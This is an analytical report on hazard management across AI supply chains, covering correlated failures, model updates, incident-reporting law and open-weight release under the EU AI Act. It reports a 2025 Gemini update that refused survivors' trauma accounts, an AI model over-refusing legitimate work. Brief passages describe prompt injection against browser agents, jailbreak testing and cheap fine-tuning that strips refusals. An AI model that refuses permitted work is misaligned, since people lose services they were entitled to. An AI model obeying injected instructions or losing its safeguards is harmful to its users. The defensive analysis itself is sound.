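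The result depends heavily on β. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the beta factor to AI systems that check one another's work. It compares its estimate with the range that IEC 61508 expects for programmable electronics of different designs. With each layer still failing 1% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Joint failures per 10,000 dangerous requests |
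|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 1 |
| 0.5% to 5% (the IEC 61508 range) | 1.5 to 6 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 46% (the estimate for AI models from seven vendors) | 46 |
| 100% (both layers always fail together) | 100 |

The 46% is a rough guide, because it comes from a simplified model in which each reviewer misses 10% of errors. The share could be higher or lower when each layer misses only 1%. Still, 46% is about ten times the upper end of the engineering range, and it applies to models from *different* companies.

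The last row is the limit a company approaches when both layers use the same model. If the chatbot's maker asks the model to check its own answers, and the model misses every mistake it made, the check adds nothing. In practice, a second pass with different instructions usually catches some errors, so β is below 100%. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when one model writes software, defends it and tries to attack it, some defects will escape all three stages.

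Human teams have a milder form of this problem. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers worked independently from the same specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents using 23 different models. They again found many common failures, although using different models helped.

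Different models can fail together if they read the same faulty information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives examples such as a corrupted search index or a faulty tool that every model uses. If a hospital's application cuts off a page of a patient's record before the models receive it, a checker from another vendor can't find an allergy listed on that page.

This makes a cruder safeguard valuable if it fails for unrelated reasons. A fixed list of maximum doses that misses 5% of dangerous answers, independently of the model, would leave 5 joint failures in 10,000. The second AI filter misses only 1% but would leave 11 if a tenth of its failures share a cause with the model's. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues more generally that safety techniques are worth more in a layered defence when their failures don't overlap.

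A company can measure the overlap by sending 10,000 dangerous test requests through both layers and recording which layer fails on each. If each layer fails on 1% of requests, the company should see about one joint failure if the layers are independent and about eleven if they share 10% of their failures (β = 10%). An integrator can't run this test alone if the provider runs both layers, because it sees only the final answer. It may not know that the filter it bought from a security firm runs on the same provider's model as its chatbot, and until someone tells it, it will log the two as separate controls even though together they protect little more than one would.

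### Hazards that no single application reveals

Companies that build on the same model share its faults, but each sees only its own failures. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models.

A single misuse can also involve several companies. Allmendinger and colleagues, who compared AI incidents with companies' filings to investors, mention deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. A fraudster can write such an advertisement with one company's model, make the video with another's and pay a third company to show it. The requests to the two models can look like ordinary marketing work. The advertising platform sees the finished scam but has little financial reason to record it as its own hazard, partly because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

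Harm to society can be even harder for a single organization to detect. In another incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. A site's staff can see that they have lost readers, but someone has to compare many sites to show that the cause is outside any one of them and that press freedom may suffer.

### Harm that builds up over months

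Sewell Setzer's months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots show why emotional dependence is hard to record as a hazard, although no court decided whether the conversations caused his death. Each reply can be harmless on its own, so testing replies one at a time could miss the dependence.

Hopkins and colleagues exclude emotional attachment and overreliance from their analysis of AI supply chains, because both occur even when one company does everything. The exclusion is reasonable, but a longer chain makes these harms harder to notice. A model provider that handles requests from thousands of applications may not know that today's conversation and last month's involve the same child. The application's maker has the whole history, but it may count long daily sessions as a success. A useful register entry would need a measurement over time, such as the share of users under 18 whose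 daily use keeps rising. It would also need an owner with the authority to act on that measurement, even if doing so costs the company revenue.

Companies seem more willing to acknowledge this kind of hazard in cars than in chatbots. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Tesla warns investors about risks from its driver-assistance systems, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly don't disclose the risk of overreliance on their chatbots.

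### Investor filings as a stand-in for hazard logs

Since hazard logs are private, nobody can count their missing entries directly. Allmendinger and colleagues' comparison of 1,901 incidents with investor filings gives an indirect measure. These are the results for two groups of incidents:

| Kind of harm | Incidents | Share whose risk type appeared in the company's filings |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as false information, security flaws and unreliable performance | 796 | 67% |
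| Harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to public information and concentrated power | 169 | 2% |

The share of system failures that companies left out of their disclosures fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. For harms to society, the share was still 96% in incidents since 2024. Companies that provided the AI system had warned of the risk in advance in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only deployed it. This fits the idea that deployers know less about the systems they use, although they may also cover AI under general warnings about defective products.

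The filings are only a rough stand-in for hazard logs, and could understate or overstate what companies have logged. Companies write them for investors, so a filing can omit a hazard that an engineer has recorded in an internal log. The study can also count a sentence such as "our AI may produce inaccurate results" as disclosure, though it would be useless as a log entry because it gives no cause, control or owner.

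The sample is also narrow. Of the 9,001 incidents the researchers collected, 6,771 involved no company that files with the US securities regulator. Limiting the sample to companies that do file excludes OpenAI, which had more incidents than any of them except Alphabet. Five companies account for 76% of the incidents in the final comparison.

The 2% figure therefore doesn't mean that companies' own logs omit 98% of harms to society. But Allmendinger and colleagues' explanation for the gap may well apply to hazard logs too. A person who suffers discrimination or a privacy breach can complain or sue, but few individuals have a claim when public information gets worse. A company then has no one pressing it to record the hazard.

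### Joint reviews, data trails and shared registers

The most direct remedy for hazards that arise from combining parts is for the companies to look for them together. Engineers in other industries already use *hazard and operability studies*, in which a team follows each flow through a design and asks what would happen if it deviated. The team works from a short list of prompts, such as "omission", "commission" (something arrives that nobody intended), "too much" and "other than". McDermid and colleagues suggest adapting this method to identify the specific hazards that a model's general weaknesses could create in a product, which is still an open problem.

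For a browser agent, the team would look at the text that flows from a web page to the model. The prompt "commission" would lead them to ask what happens if the page contains an instruction that the user never gave. The provider knows how often its model obeys such instructions, and the browser's maker knows which accounts the agent can reach. Together they can write the hazard down, choose a control and name an owner. The review would also expose controls that each company leaves to the other, because each would have to say what it expects the other to do.

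A provider with thousands of customers can't attend thousands of reviews. It could hold one for each common type of product, for example with ten makers of medical letter software, but those companies are competitors and may not want to describe their designs to one another. In the United States, a provider that helps with a customer's design may also take on more liability. Reviews also cover only the combinations that people think of, and an agent may choose a tool that nobody listed.

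Neumann and Singh propose that auditors trace data through the points where components meet. In the mental health example, a trace would show exactly where ordinary stress came to be treated as a crisis. It would also contain an employee's private messages, and somebody would have to hold the combined record on behalf of several companies. Neumann and Singh acknowledge that disclosing safety instructions can help attackers get around them, and suggest disclosing them selectively, for example to an auditor rather than the public.

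Shared faults need a sector-wide register. Companies that make the same kind of product would report hazards to it, and an industry body or regulator would look for repeats. An omission seen once at each of ten hospitals would then appear ten times. The *UK Core Hazard Log* is a modest precedent, since it covers every product built on one specification. The internal databases that Deng and colleagues describe could supply much of the material.

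Companies may hesitate to contribute to the register, because an entry could help a competitor, an attacker or someone suing them. They could submit entries anonymously, but then nobody could ask them for details. They might also contribute entries too vague to use. In Allmendinger and colleagues' study, only 1% of incidents led a company to revise its filing with specifics about what had happened. A small company might copy the whole register into its own log without checking which hazards apply to its product.

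A register also can't make anyone responsible for a hazard that belongs to no single product. Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to hold companies to account for harms to society, for instance by fining them, so that these harms become financial risks worth managing. This could work when one company's decision caused the harm, as with the search changes that affected Turkish news sites. Fining anyone is much harder when a scam's text, video and advertisement came through three different companies, so an authority would first have to find out what each company could have seen.

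## Model updates and incident reports after the handover

The hospital accepted about 20 faulty letters a month based on tests with one version of the model. When the provider replaces that version, the software company's omission rate comes from a model that the hospital no longer uses. The safety team in the RobotCorp trial planned for this by requiring revalidation before a new model version could merge code. An integrator that wants to do the same has to fit its tests into the provider's timetable.

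### Version names and notice of retirement

Providers usually give each version of a model its own name, often with a date in it, so that an integrator can keep using the version it tested. This works until the provider retires the version and requests to it start to fail.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. But its own list shows that some customers got only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose shutdown on 14 January 2027 was announced on 14 October 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises 60 days' notice, whereas an earlier version gave six months as the general minimum. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months from release to retirement.

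| | Notice before retirement | What can move or stop an integrator sooner |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Safety or compliance concerns |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Clouds run by partners, such as Amazon Bedrock, set their own dates |
| Google | At least 2 weeks for previews | Names ending in "latest" switch to each new release after 2 weeks' notice |
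| Microsoft (reselling models) | 60 days; 30 for previews | Emergency retirement over security or compliance |

Google writes that its stable models "usually don't change", but this is not a guarantee. Microsoft's *model retirements* sets a fixed life of 18 months for most models and allows no extensions. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o from its cloud in March 2026, it automatically moved customers with standard deployments to GPT-5.1. Customers can switch off these upgrades, but then their application stops working on the retirement date. Microsoft advises companies with high-risk uses to certify each new version and then upgrade manually. It usually offers the replacement for testing about 90 days before it retires the old version.

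### The Gemini update of May 2025

In spring 2025 Google offered a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro under a name ending in "03-25". On 6 May it released a newer preview, 05-06, and redirected the old name to it. Kilpatrick (2025) announced the change for Google in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* and told developers they didn't need to take any action.

Jack Darcy, a developer in Brisbane, had built applications that help survivors of sexual violence record what happened to them and turn it into a structured report for legal use. According to Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support*, therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used the applications. After the update, the model refused to process such accounts even with Google's adjustable safety filters turned off, and some people encountered the refusal in the middle of an intake interview. InnerPiece, another developer's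 app for people with post-traumatic stress, failed in the same way. Google confirmed that it knew of the report but did not explain the change at the time.

The evidence comes from the developers themselves, and nobody published refusal rates for the two versions. Google had also labelled the model a preview, and its documentation allowed for changes. *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's forum, accepts this but argues that a date in a model's name tells customers the version is fixed. Google later redirected the 05-06 name too, according to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*.

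Close contact with Google didn't help one affected developer, who wrote in *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering* that they had met Google staff several times and were about to sign a contract worth five figures a month. The developer was the natural party to manage this hazard, since only they knew who the app's users were, but Google alone had caused it.

Checking the version field in each reply would have caught the switch. In the forum thread, a developer posted a reply from Google's servers that listed 05-06 in that field, although the request was for 03-25. An integrator can store the field with every letter and raise an alarm when it differs from the version in the hazard log. The check has to be automatic, because a developer who learns of the switch from users will already have served them the wrong model.

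### Changes under an unchanged name

The version field doesn't show changes to the software and hardware that run a model, or to the filters around it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists what integrators can see after such changes: less accurate answers, more refusals of requests that used to work, and output in a format the next program can't read.

Anthropic documented an accidental drop in answer quality in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). From 5 August 2025, it mistakenly sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the answers were worse. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some customers got far more bad answers than others. The share of misrouted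 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two integrators using the same model name could therefore have seen very different quality, depending on where they bought access.

Two further faults began in late August, one of which could put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic took about a month to start fixing the first fault and finished in mid-September.

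An unannounced model change may make the evidence field in a hazard log wrong without any sign of it. *Silent Updates* (2026) makes the same point about legal documents, since the model a provider described to regulators may differ from the one its customers receive. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds that a large enough shift in a regulated product's behaviour may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator, even though the product's own code hasn't changed.

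### What a retest costs

Suppose the software company wants to know whether a new version omits allergies from 3% of letters instead of 2%. It needs enough test letters to tell a real rise from chance. If it tests each version on a separate sample, the number of letters per version is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new omission rates. The value 1.96 for the first *z* limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 for the second gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real:

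$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.0196 + 0.0291)}{0.01^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

The number depends mostly on how small a rise the company wants to detect:

| Rise in the omission rate | Test letters per version |
|---|---|
| 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% to 6% | 370 |

If finding every allergy in a record beforehand takes ten minutes, 3,800 records take about 630 hours. A full-time employee works about 340 hours in a two-month notice period, so a company that starts when the retirement email arrives needs nearly two people working only on this.

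The company can reduce the work by running the same records through both versions. If half of the old version's omissions recur in the new one, about 2,350 records are enough. The company has to collect the old version's results on those records before the provider withdraws that version.

Rerunning a few test letters each week gives weak protection against small increases in failures. With 200 letters, the company would have about a one in ten chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% in a given week. Weekly tests at the 5% significance level would also produce two or three false alarms a year. Small tests can still catch large failures. If an update made the model refuse 30% of survivors' accounts, a test of 20 accounts would almost certainly include at least one refusal.

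*RADE* (2026) proposes a measure suited to such failures, the share of fixed test requests for which the *type* of outcome changes between versions, for example from an answer to a refusal. As *RADE* acknowledges, the measure misses changes in content when the type stays the same, so it would not detect that a new version leaves the allergy out of a letter.

An application may also use a model several times for one request, for example to check safety, work out what the user wants, rewrite a search query, write the answer and format it. *AI Assurance* (2026), which gives this example, recommends revalidating each step when the model changes. Testing whole letters would show the software company that omissions had increased, but not which step had caused the increase.

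If 50 companies make letter-drafting tools, each may prepare its own set of 3,800 records. A provider or industry body could instead prepare one set for all of them. The shared set wouldn't measure any one hospital's omission rate, but it could show whether a new version omits more allergies than the previous one.

### Who must report an incident

Regulators have concentrated on getting reports from companies to authorities:

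| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the most widespread harm |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | The system's maker, then authorities | Immediately |
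| California's SB 53 | Frontier model developers | The state's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier model developers | The state | 72 hours |

The Code of Practice adds detail to Article 55. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories of the Code's safety chapter commit to tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents and possible fixes, with resources proportionate to the incident's severity and their model's involvement. The Code's detailed measures set deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report. Under these measures, signatories also tell integrators and users about any direct channel for reporting incidents, though integrators don't have to use it.

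None of these rules requires a model provider to warn integrators affected by a fault, or an integrator to tell its model provider about one. Article 26 comes closest, but it requires the hospital to report to the software company, not to the model provider.

Suppose an application drafts a letter that omits an allergy, and the patient dies. If the application counts as a medical device in the EU, device rules replace most of Article 73, and the software company has to report the death to an authority but not to the model provider. If the provider never hears of the death, it has nothing to report under Article 55, and other companies that draft letters with the same model don't learn of it either.

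The rules on warnings from the provider have a similar gap. If its engineers find that a new version loses more details from long records, no serious incident has happened yet, so no deadline starts. The strongest argument that the provider must tell integrators rests on its general duty to keep their documentation up to date, but that duty sets no deadline for a warning. The American laws are even less relevant here because they mainly concern catastrophic harm, such as harm from a stolen model or from a loss of control over one.

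The law can require such a warning. Under the EU's data protection law, a company that processes personal data for another must tell it about a breach without undue delay. A provider that leaked the hospital's patient records would have to tell the hospital, while one that discovered its model was leaving allergies out of the letters would probably only have to revise a document.

### Recalls and vulnerability notices

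In the United States, when cars from several manufacturers contain the same defective part, the part's maker and each car manufacturer must report it to the road safety regulator, and the manufacturers must notify owners. Takata filed such reports in 2015 for airbag inflators that could explode, and car companies recalled vehicles based on them. The scheme works because manufacturers know which cars contain which part.

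Software security has similar practices. A researcher or customer who finds a flaw usually tells the maker in confidence, the maker prepares a fix, and a public notice then names the affected versions. The maker doesn't need a list of customers, because each company can check whether it uses one of those versions. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes parts of this compulsory. Since September 2026 manufacturers have had to inform affected users about flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027 a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will also have to report it to the component's maker. Integrators of foundation models lack a duty like this, but the Act's version covers only weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so it wouldn't apply to a model that fails to take allergies into account when nobody has attacked it.

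Providers could copy the format without a new law. A notice might read, "Version X omits more facts than version W from inputs above 30 pages." An integrator that stores the model version with every letter could then find the letters to recheck. Security notices normally come with a repaired version, but retraining a model may take months and bring back other faults. Until a repaired model is ready, the software company might have to switch models or have doctors check long records by hand.

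### Voluntary channels

Much of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from journalists. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository collect cases individually, while the OECD's monitor groups news reports automatically. More than two thirds of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied came from the OECD's monitor. The companies that provided or deployed the systems had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. That figure can't include confidential warnings between companies, but it suggests that few companies volunteer such information publicly.

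Some channels for sharing incident reports are meant for companies. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, launched a scheme in 2024 for sharing anonymised reports of attacks on AI systems and other incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large model providers, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. There is little public evidence of how much companies use either. The Forum's agreement covers only providers, so it leaves out companies that build on their models, such as one that makes letter-drafting software.

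Ordinary feedback has the clearest record of being used. Anthropic began investigating its 2025 faults because users kept complaining, and it credits their specific examples with helping to isolate the causes. But it found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't at first connect a surge of them to its change of 29 August. An integrator helps engineers much more by sending the date, the model version, 20 failed cases and the failure rates before and after than by complaining that answers have got worse.

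Those cases may contain patients' records, which the software company can't simply forward. Anthropic's privacy controls similarly limited its engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. These controls protect customers, and finding faults faster wouldn't justify removing them. The software company could recreate the failure with an invented patient's record and send that instead, if the model also drops the allergy from it.

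Liability discourages both sides from reporting problems. A provider's warning could help an injured patient prove that the model was defective. An integrator that reports a problem could reveal that it broke a condition of the usage policy, such as a requirement for human review, and the provider could then suspend its access. To encourage reporting, legislators could bar the use of a report as evidence against the company that sent it, while leaving the patient free to prove the facts in other ways. Providers could promise not to suspend a customer solely because it reported its own failure.

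Providers often don't know whom to warn. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own interface, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. A company that supplies a hospital's software and buys Claude through Amazon might never appear on Anthropic's mailing list. A provider also may not know what its direct customers have built. A public notice tied to the model version would reach companies on any cloud, if each company assigned someone to read it.

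## Open-weight release and modified models

A software company can avoid its provider's retirement dates by running an *open-weight model* itself. Some providers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced and that determine its answers, and anyone can then download the model and run it without the provider's involvement. The weights change only if the company changes them, so the omission rate it measured this year should still apply next year, as long as the records and the surrounding software stay the same. But the company also loses the protection that the provider supplied with the hosted service.

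### Controls that end with the download

| Control | Provider of a hosted model | After download | What the downstream company can do, and the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Can improve them for everyone | They remain until somebody modifies the model | Retest them after any modification |
| Filters on requests and answers | Runs them for its customers | None, unless the company adds one | Run its own filter, which takes computing power, testing and staff time |
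| Monitoring | Sees attacks and failures across many customers | None | Log its own traffic, but it can't see anyone else's |
| Suspension | Can cut off a customer | None | Switch off its own application, but not another company's copy |
| Updates | Installs fixes for everyone, sometimes without notice | Can only publish a new version | Watch for new versions, then test and install them; the first careful test may take hundreds of hours |

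A filter is the easiest of these to replace, though not cheap. Suppose a medication chatbot gets 100,000 harmless questions a month and its filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, or 500. If an employee spends five minutes on each, that takes about 42 hours a month. A provider can spread the cost of improving a filter over thousands of customers, but the chatbot's maker has to pay for all of it.

A provider that hosts its model can suspend a customer's access, and no downstream company can do this in its place. OpenAI could cut off FoloToy, whose talking bear used GPT-4o, but if the bear had run on a downloaded model, the provider could at most have sued FoloToy over the licence. Once a provider has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies or filter requests to them, so its last effective control over hazards such as instructions for a nerve agent is the decision to publish.

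The discharge-letter tool needs these controls less, and its hazard log can leave out silent model changes and sudden suspensions. Patients' records can stay on the hospital's own computers, but somebody has to keep those computers running and secure. The company may also want to compress the model to run it on cheaper hardware, and would then have to measure omissions again.

Many companies rent an open-weight model from a cloud company that has downloaded it. The cloud company can filter content, monitor use, suspend customers and change which version of the model it runs. But it didn't train the model and may know little about where the model fails, so an integrator should ask which model file the cloud company runs and whether it has compressed the model.

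### The exemption for open-source models

Article 53(1) of the AI Act requires model providers to document their models for integrators and, on request, for the authorities. Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from both duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who qualifies for this exemption and make clear that publishing the weights isn't enough.

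The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The provider may ask for credit, require people to share modified versions on the same terms, and verify users' identity if it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country. It may also place proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, forbids redistribution or requires companies with many users to obtain a further licence.

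Meta's licences for its Llama models fail on the last point because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. Moonshot AI's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 is a harder case. It requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. The Commission accepts requirements to give credit but lists restrictions based on the number of users as disqualifying. Kimi K2's licence probably passes, because large companies only have to display the name and need no further permission.

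The provider also can't make money from access to the model. The European Commission considers it payment if the provider makes support contracts compulsory or hosts the model only on a website that charges users or shows them paid advertisements. Collecting personal data also counts as payment, unless the provider uses the data only for the model's security. A provider may still sell optional services alongside a free model.

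Finally, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The usage information must cover at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a product.

A model with systemic risk never qualifies for the open-source exemption, however open its licence. A provider can't regain the exemption by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission doesn't accept them as a reason to remove the classification. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk after its release, and the provider's extra duties then start at once. By then, thousands of people may have copies. The provider can still write the missing documentation, but it can't add safeguards to those copies.

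Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of the AI Office's first formal requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published that summary, although Virkkunen put the number at about twenty.

### Does publishing the weights replace the documentation?

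The Commission cites the Act's recitals to justify the exemption, saying that open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and that publishing the weights, architecture and usage information already ensures a high level of transparency. Another, more practical argument is that a university group giving a model away doesn't know who builds on it, and might stop publishing if it had to answer questions from every company that did.

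The argument from transparency is weaker than it looks. A file of 70 billion numbers is open to inspection, but no engineer can read from it how often the model drops an allergy. That leaves the usage information, which an exempt provider must publish but doesn't have to explain to anyone:

| What an integrator can get | Provider without the exemption | Exempt provider |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and limitations | Enough for a "good understanding" | Published as part of the usage information |
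| Types of input and output, and integration instructions | Yes | Yes, published |
| Type, origin and preparation of the training data | Yes | Only the public summary of training content |
| Answers to its own questions | Within 14 days, if the provider signed the Code of Practice | No commitment |
| Earlier versions of the documentation | Provider keeps them for ten years, if it signed | No commitment |

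The last two rows come from the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). The chapter's commitments don't apply to exempt models.

The exemption takes less away from the letter-drafting company than its opponents might expect, because Annex XII never required providers to report an omission rate. The company does lose a contact who has to answer when it asks for that rate.

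A provider that publishes an almost empty model card for a general-purpose model may not be exempt, because it has hardly published the model's limitations. It would then owe integrators the full documentation. Many of the unedited templates that Rao and colleagues found on Hugging Face, however, belong to models too small or specialised to count as general-purpose. An integrator that complained would have to show both that the card falls short of the conditions and that the provider withheld documents.

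### Testing without the provider's permission

The best argument for releasing weights openly is that downstream companies can look for hazards themselves. If the licence permits any use, the maker of a medication chatbot can try to jailbreak a downloaded model without risking suspension for breaking a usage policy. It can also run the model and its filter separately and count how often both fail on the same request, which it can't do alone when a provider runs both.

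Evidence about a fixed file also stays useful over time. Ten makers of letter-drafting software that run the same file can pool their test results, and after a few years they may have the kind of operating history that IEC 61508 accepts for older software. Independent researchers can repeat the tests. When a patient is harmed, an investigator can run the same patient record through the same model, even if the provider no longer supports it.

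Attackers can also download an open-weight model. Someone who wants to plant hidden instructions in a hospital referral can test attacks on a private copy until one works, and the provider won't see the failed attempts. The software company's other controls, such as not letting the model send letters or open other patients' records, then matter more than the model's resistance to these attacks.

Open weights let a company measure a model's hazards, but a small firm that lacks the staff to test a rented model will also lack the staff to test a downloaded one, and it will have servers to maintain as well. Open weights help such a firm mainly if larger firms, universities or public institutes publish their test results for the same weights.

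### What an open model's card passes on

In its model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past their refusals, and that it would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. It also told developers that they might need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's products.

| Hazard | OpenAI's information or control | Left to the developer |
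|---|---|---|
| Someone retrains the model for harm | OpenAI simulated this before release and judged that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk | Nothing it can do about other people's copies |
| Filters and monitoring are missing | A warning | Build them |
| The model's written reasoning contains harmful or false text | Advice not to show it to users unfiltered | Filter or summarise it |
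| The model invents facts | In one test of questions about people, the larger model did so 49% of the time | Measure the rate in its own application |

The 49% figure is a useful warning but a poor estimate for discharge letters, because the model had to answer from memory, whereas a model drafting a letter is given the patient's record.

The card gives a developer more useful information than many commercial contracts do. But it doesn't formally hand the hazards over to the developer, because anyone can download the model without reading the card, and no named person at the developer has to accept the hazards. OpenAI also has no list of the people who downloaded the model and would need a warning about a new fault.

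### The one-third test

A company that downloads a model often trains it further on its own data, which is called *fine-tuning*. The Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model and so must document it, but the Commission's guidelines supply a test. The company becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

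A common approximation for the computing power used in training is

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where *P* is the number of the model's parameters (its weights) and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters the same, so *P* cancels out when the two amounts are compared:

$$\frac{C_{\text{change}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{D_{\text{change}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

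Suppose the original model has 70 billion parameters and its provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The software company fine-tunes the model on 50,000 old records with their discharge letters, at 10,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. Training on these 1.5 billion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, which is 0.01% of the original training and less than 1/3,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the company would need to train on 5 trillion tokens, or about 167 million patients' records at three passes each.

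If a modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations (about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10<sup>25</sup> for a systemic-risk model. In the example, the threshold for ordinary models would apply, and the company would reach it at 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. A modifier can therefore become a provider after about one-sixtieth as much training because the original provider disclosed too little. The letter company would still be about 50 times below the fixed threshold.

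The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models alike, since the same fine-tuning data takes more computing power on a larger model. It expects few modifiers to reach the threshold at present. A spokesperson told The Stack that companies making only a small modification should not be "unduly burdened" (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*).

The test appears to be unchanged since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but the Commission's page gives 18 July 2025. The AI Office has since published answers to common questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, these explain how duties may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control of the resulting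 system. The Commission has said its approach may change as the market does, and its guidelines don't bind the courts.

### What a modifier has to document

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own change. If the letter company somehow crossed it, the company would describe the records it trained on and what it did with them. Its copyright policy and public summary would also cover only the added data. The original provider's documents would still have to cover the rest.

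This division works if the original documents exist and reach the integrator. With an exempt open model, there may be only a model card. The limit on documentation also doesn't remove a modifier's duties on systemic risk. If the modifier of a systemic-risk model crosses the threshold, the Commission presumes that the new model poses systemic risk too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

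Responsibility for modifications below the threshold is less clear. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, reads the guidelines as implying that compliance stays with the original provider, even though it had no part in the modification. But Orrick also sees an exception when a company markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. Read broadly, this exception would cover most fine-tuned models, because people who upload them usually do so under their own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a narrower view. It describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances and ties these to the one-third test. A company that gives a fine-tuned model a new brand should get legal advice before relying on the FAQ.

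The number of operations is also not the only way to acquire duties:

| What the company does | Its role under the Act |
|---|---|
| Builds an application on an unmodified model and sells it | Provider of the AI system, not of the model |
| Fine-tunes below the threshold | Probably the same, unless it markets the model under its own name |
| Fine-tunes above the threshold | Also provider of the modified model, with duties limited to the change |
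| Fine-tunes through the provider's own interface | Depends on the case; who controls the weights may be an important factor |
| Uses a model whose maker clearly excluded the EU market, and sells the application there | Provider of the model as well as the system |
| Modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk | May become the provider of the high-risk system, whatever computing power it used |

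The row on excluded markets could surprise a small firm. If a developer abroad clearly prohibits distribution of its model in the EU, an integrator that overlooks the notice and sells a product there that uses the model becomes responsible for documenting the model, which it didn't train and may know little about.

The last row concerns the system, not the model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, notes that such a change can also affect the original system's provider, which may have to support the new provider even though its own product was never high-risk. A company could trigger this by rewriting a page of instructions, without training the model.

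### Small changes that weaken safeguards

The one-third test measures how much computing power went into a modification, not how it changed the model. Williams and colleagues distinguish companies that deliberately remove a model's safeguards from those that accidentally weaken them while improving the model for a legitimate purpose. Both kinds of change take far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

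In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could damage a model's safety training even when the data was harmless and the user had no bad intentions. The same year, another team reported removing most of the refusals from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

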